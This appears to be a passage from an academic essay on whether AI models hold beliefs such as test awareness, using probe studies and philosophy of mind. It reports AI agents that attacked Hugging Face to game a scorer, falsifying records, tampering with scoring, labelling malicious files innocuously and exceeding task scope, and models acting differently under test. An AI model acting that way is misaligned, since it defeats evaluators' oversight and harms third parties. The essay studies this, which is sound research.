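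The first conclusion is well supported, but the results don't show that the second probe is closer to detecting a belief. A model might reasonably mistake a bare multiple-choice question for a test, even if the question was rewritten from someone's ordinary request, so a probe for the belief might also classify most of the rewritten requests as tests. The casual test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues, and it is hard to see how a model could tell from such a line that someone was testing it. A probe that classifies all of them as tests has more likely learned to recognise the dataset they came from.

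Measurements of test awareness also depend partly on how researchers word their prompts. Researchers often find a direction for test awareness by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), two directions built from different wordings of the same idea are much less alike than two built from one wording and different examples. This dependence on wording weakens comparisons between models, including claims that larger models are more aware of tests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* criticises the measurement and, like Devbunova, leaves open whether models represent that they are being tested.

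To distinguish a model's belief that it is being tested from a response to layout, a researcher could keep the layout the same and change what it is evidence of. For example, she could put the same multiple-choice question after the sentence "My daughter brought this home from school and I want to check her answers." A state that tracks layout should stay the same, but a belief about being tested should weaken. She could also precede a realistic request with a credible message saying that the request is part of a test. The belief should then strengthen, although the request looks no more artificial.

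She would still need to show that the state works as a belief rather than a supposition. If the model believes it is in a test and wants a good grade, it should stop making jokes when it learns that the graders dislike them. Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests and found a direction whose removal suppressed this behaviour. This is good evidence that such a state can guide what a model does, but weak evidence that other models have a similar state, because the researchers had trained the behaviour into this one.

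| Rival contents or attitudes | What would separate them | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a test", or "This is laid out like a benchmark" | Whether the state weakens when a benchmark question comes with an everyday explanation | Not in these studies; Devbunova changed the layout but gave no explanation |
| "This is a test", or "This looks artificial" | Whether the state strengthens when the model learns that a realistic request is a test | Not in these studies; more realistic prompts changed both |
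| Believing that this is a test, or only supposing it | Whether the model acts on what it learns about the graders | Not in these studies |
| A genuine belief, or a non-conscious state that works exactly like one | Nothing: **same behaviour everywhere** | No observation of behaviour could help |

Someone who thinks what a state does determines whether it is a belief will say the last pair are the same thing. Searle would say only the first is a belief.

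### Predicting and correcting behaviour

Developers can often correct a system without settling what its states are about. Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The autoencoder's descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. A developer can repair such data without deciding whether the model believed the user was Russian or only had a state that made Russian output more likely.

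The same is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, prevent agents from communicating, or tell them accurately how the scoring works. Explaining the scoring should help most if they attacked to learn about the scorer, and cutting off communication if they were following requests. The company could try each change in a safe copy of the test and see which prevents similar behaviour. To choose between the changes, it needs to know what the agents' states respond to and what those states cause.

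Forecasting a model's behaviour requires a detailed account of the causes and effects of its internal states. Suppose a model behaves better whenever its supposed test-awareness state is active. If the state responds only to artificial prompts, more realistic tests will show how the model normally behaves. If it responds to any evidence of a test, realistic tests may not show this, since the model could recognise one from a news report or a file name. The difference between these two contents matters to a forecaster because they involve different causes and effects, whereas two contents with the same causes and effects would lead her to the same forecast.

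### Deception, blame and trust

To deceive people is to try to make them believe something one takes to be false. So calling a system deceptive involves claims about what it represents as true and what it wants someone else to believe. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked hard to falsify their own records. In the cases METR saw, whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer. In its scans, METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding things from people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding labels that agents put on malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

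A falsified record would have misled anyone at OpenAI who relied on it, but the agents may not have intended to mislead OpenAI's staff. Whether they did depends on how they represented the scorer. If they represented it as a program that assigns passes, they may have been trying to get a pass without trying to make any person believe something false. If they represented it as whoever judges the record, their aim included misleading any person who judged it. An investigator could test this by telling an agent that only a human researcher, and no program, will read its record. If the agent still falsifies the record, we have much better grounds for calling it deceptive towards people.

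We normally hold someone answerable for an act only if they knew what they were doing under the relevant description. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is fairly good evidence that the agent acted intentionally under the description "going beyond what the task allows". A few agents responded to reasons against what they were doing, though METR found that ethical concerns rarely made much difference. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering.

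Whether systems like these deserve blame is a further question, and for someone like Searle the answer may depend on whether they are conscious. People can hold OpenAI responsible without answering it, because a company can be responsible for harm its product causes, whether or not the product has intentions.

To trust a system's stated reasons, we also have to make a claim about content, because those reasons have to match the state that caused the action. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who mistakes an autoencoder's descriptions for a model's true thoughts might take the lack of a bad motive in them as proof that the model has none. They also point out that developers can usually check descriptions of ordinary behaviour by other methods, but have no such check for hidden goals in released models, where they most need one.

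When such a check is available, it can give good grounds for trust. Šekrst and Geld report a case in which a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated an earlier answer. According to the autoencoder's description, the model was using a stored answer. Researchers confirmed this by tracing the features that had contributed to the output, which is much stronger evidence than the description alone.

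### With or without mental terms

Because many of these claims go beyond the evidence, some researchers prefer to avoid mental terms. Freire and colleagues point out that even a verb such as "says" encourages readers to think of a chatbot as a speaker with intentions. They suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose objectives and limits come from the people who design and use it. The term does not imply human-like motives or moral responsibility. Similarly, a developer could report that a certain activation rises when prompts look like benchmarks and that the model then refuses more requests, without deciding whether the model believes anything.

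The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland argue more radically that belief and desire are crude ideas from everyday psychology that science may abandon. One could argue that these ideas suit AI systems even less, because such systems are very different from people. In principle, an engineer could also explain and predict everything a network does from its algorithm and its surroundings.

Chalmers agrees that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a system's behaviour better. But he thinks such explanations may be too complicated for people to understand, don't give the system's reasons for acting, and may miss general patterns. He thinks systems can have several good explanations and that researchers may need to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise terms, but he expects them to keep some notion of goals and of models of the world.

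The Hugging Face attack supports Chalmers's point about general patterns. Agents tried to replace the programs in the test, falsify their records, tamper with the scoring and find out how the scorer worked. These activities have little in common as computations, but they all make sense if the agents wanted a pass and thought a scorer would read their records. This explanation also predicts that if OpenAI had blocked one method, many agents would have tried another. The check they worked so hard to fool didn't exist, so no fact about the actual scoring could explain their effort. An account of every activation in 1,200 agents over several days would contain the explanation, but nobody could find it without some idea of what the agents were trying to do.

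However, this supports only the kind of goals and models that Chalmers attributes even to a thermostat. Freire and colleagues accept such functional descriptions, so they disagree with Chalmers less than it may seem. They could all accept that the agents had the goal of passing and wrongly represented how OpenAI would score them. An investigator who says "the agents wanted to pass" in this sense is predicting what the agents would do if their circumstances changed. She is not saying that they deserve blame, and she would need further evidence to say that they meant to deceive anyone.
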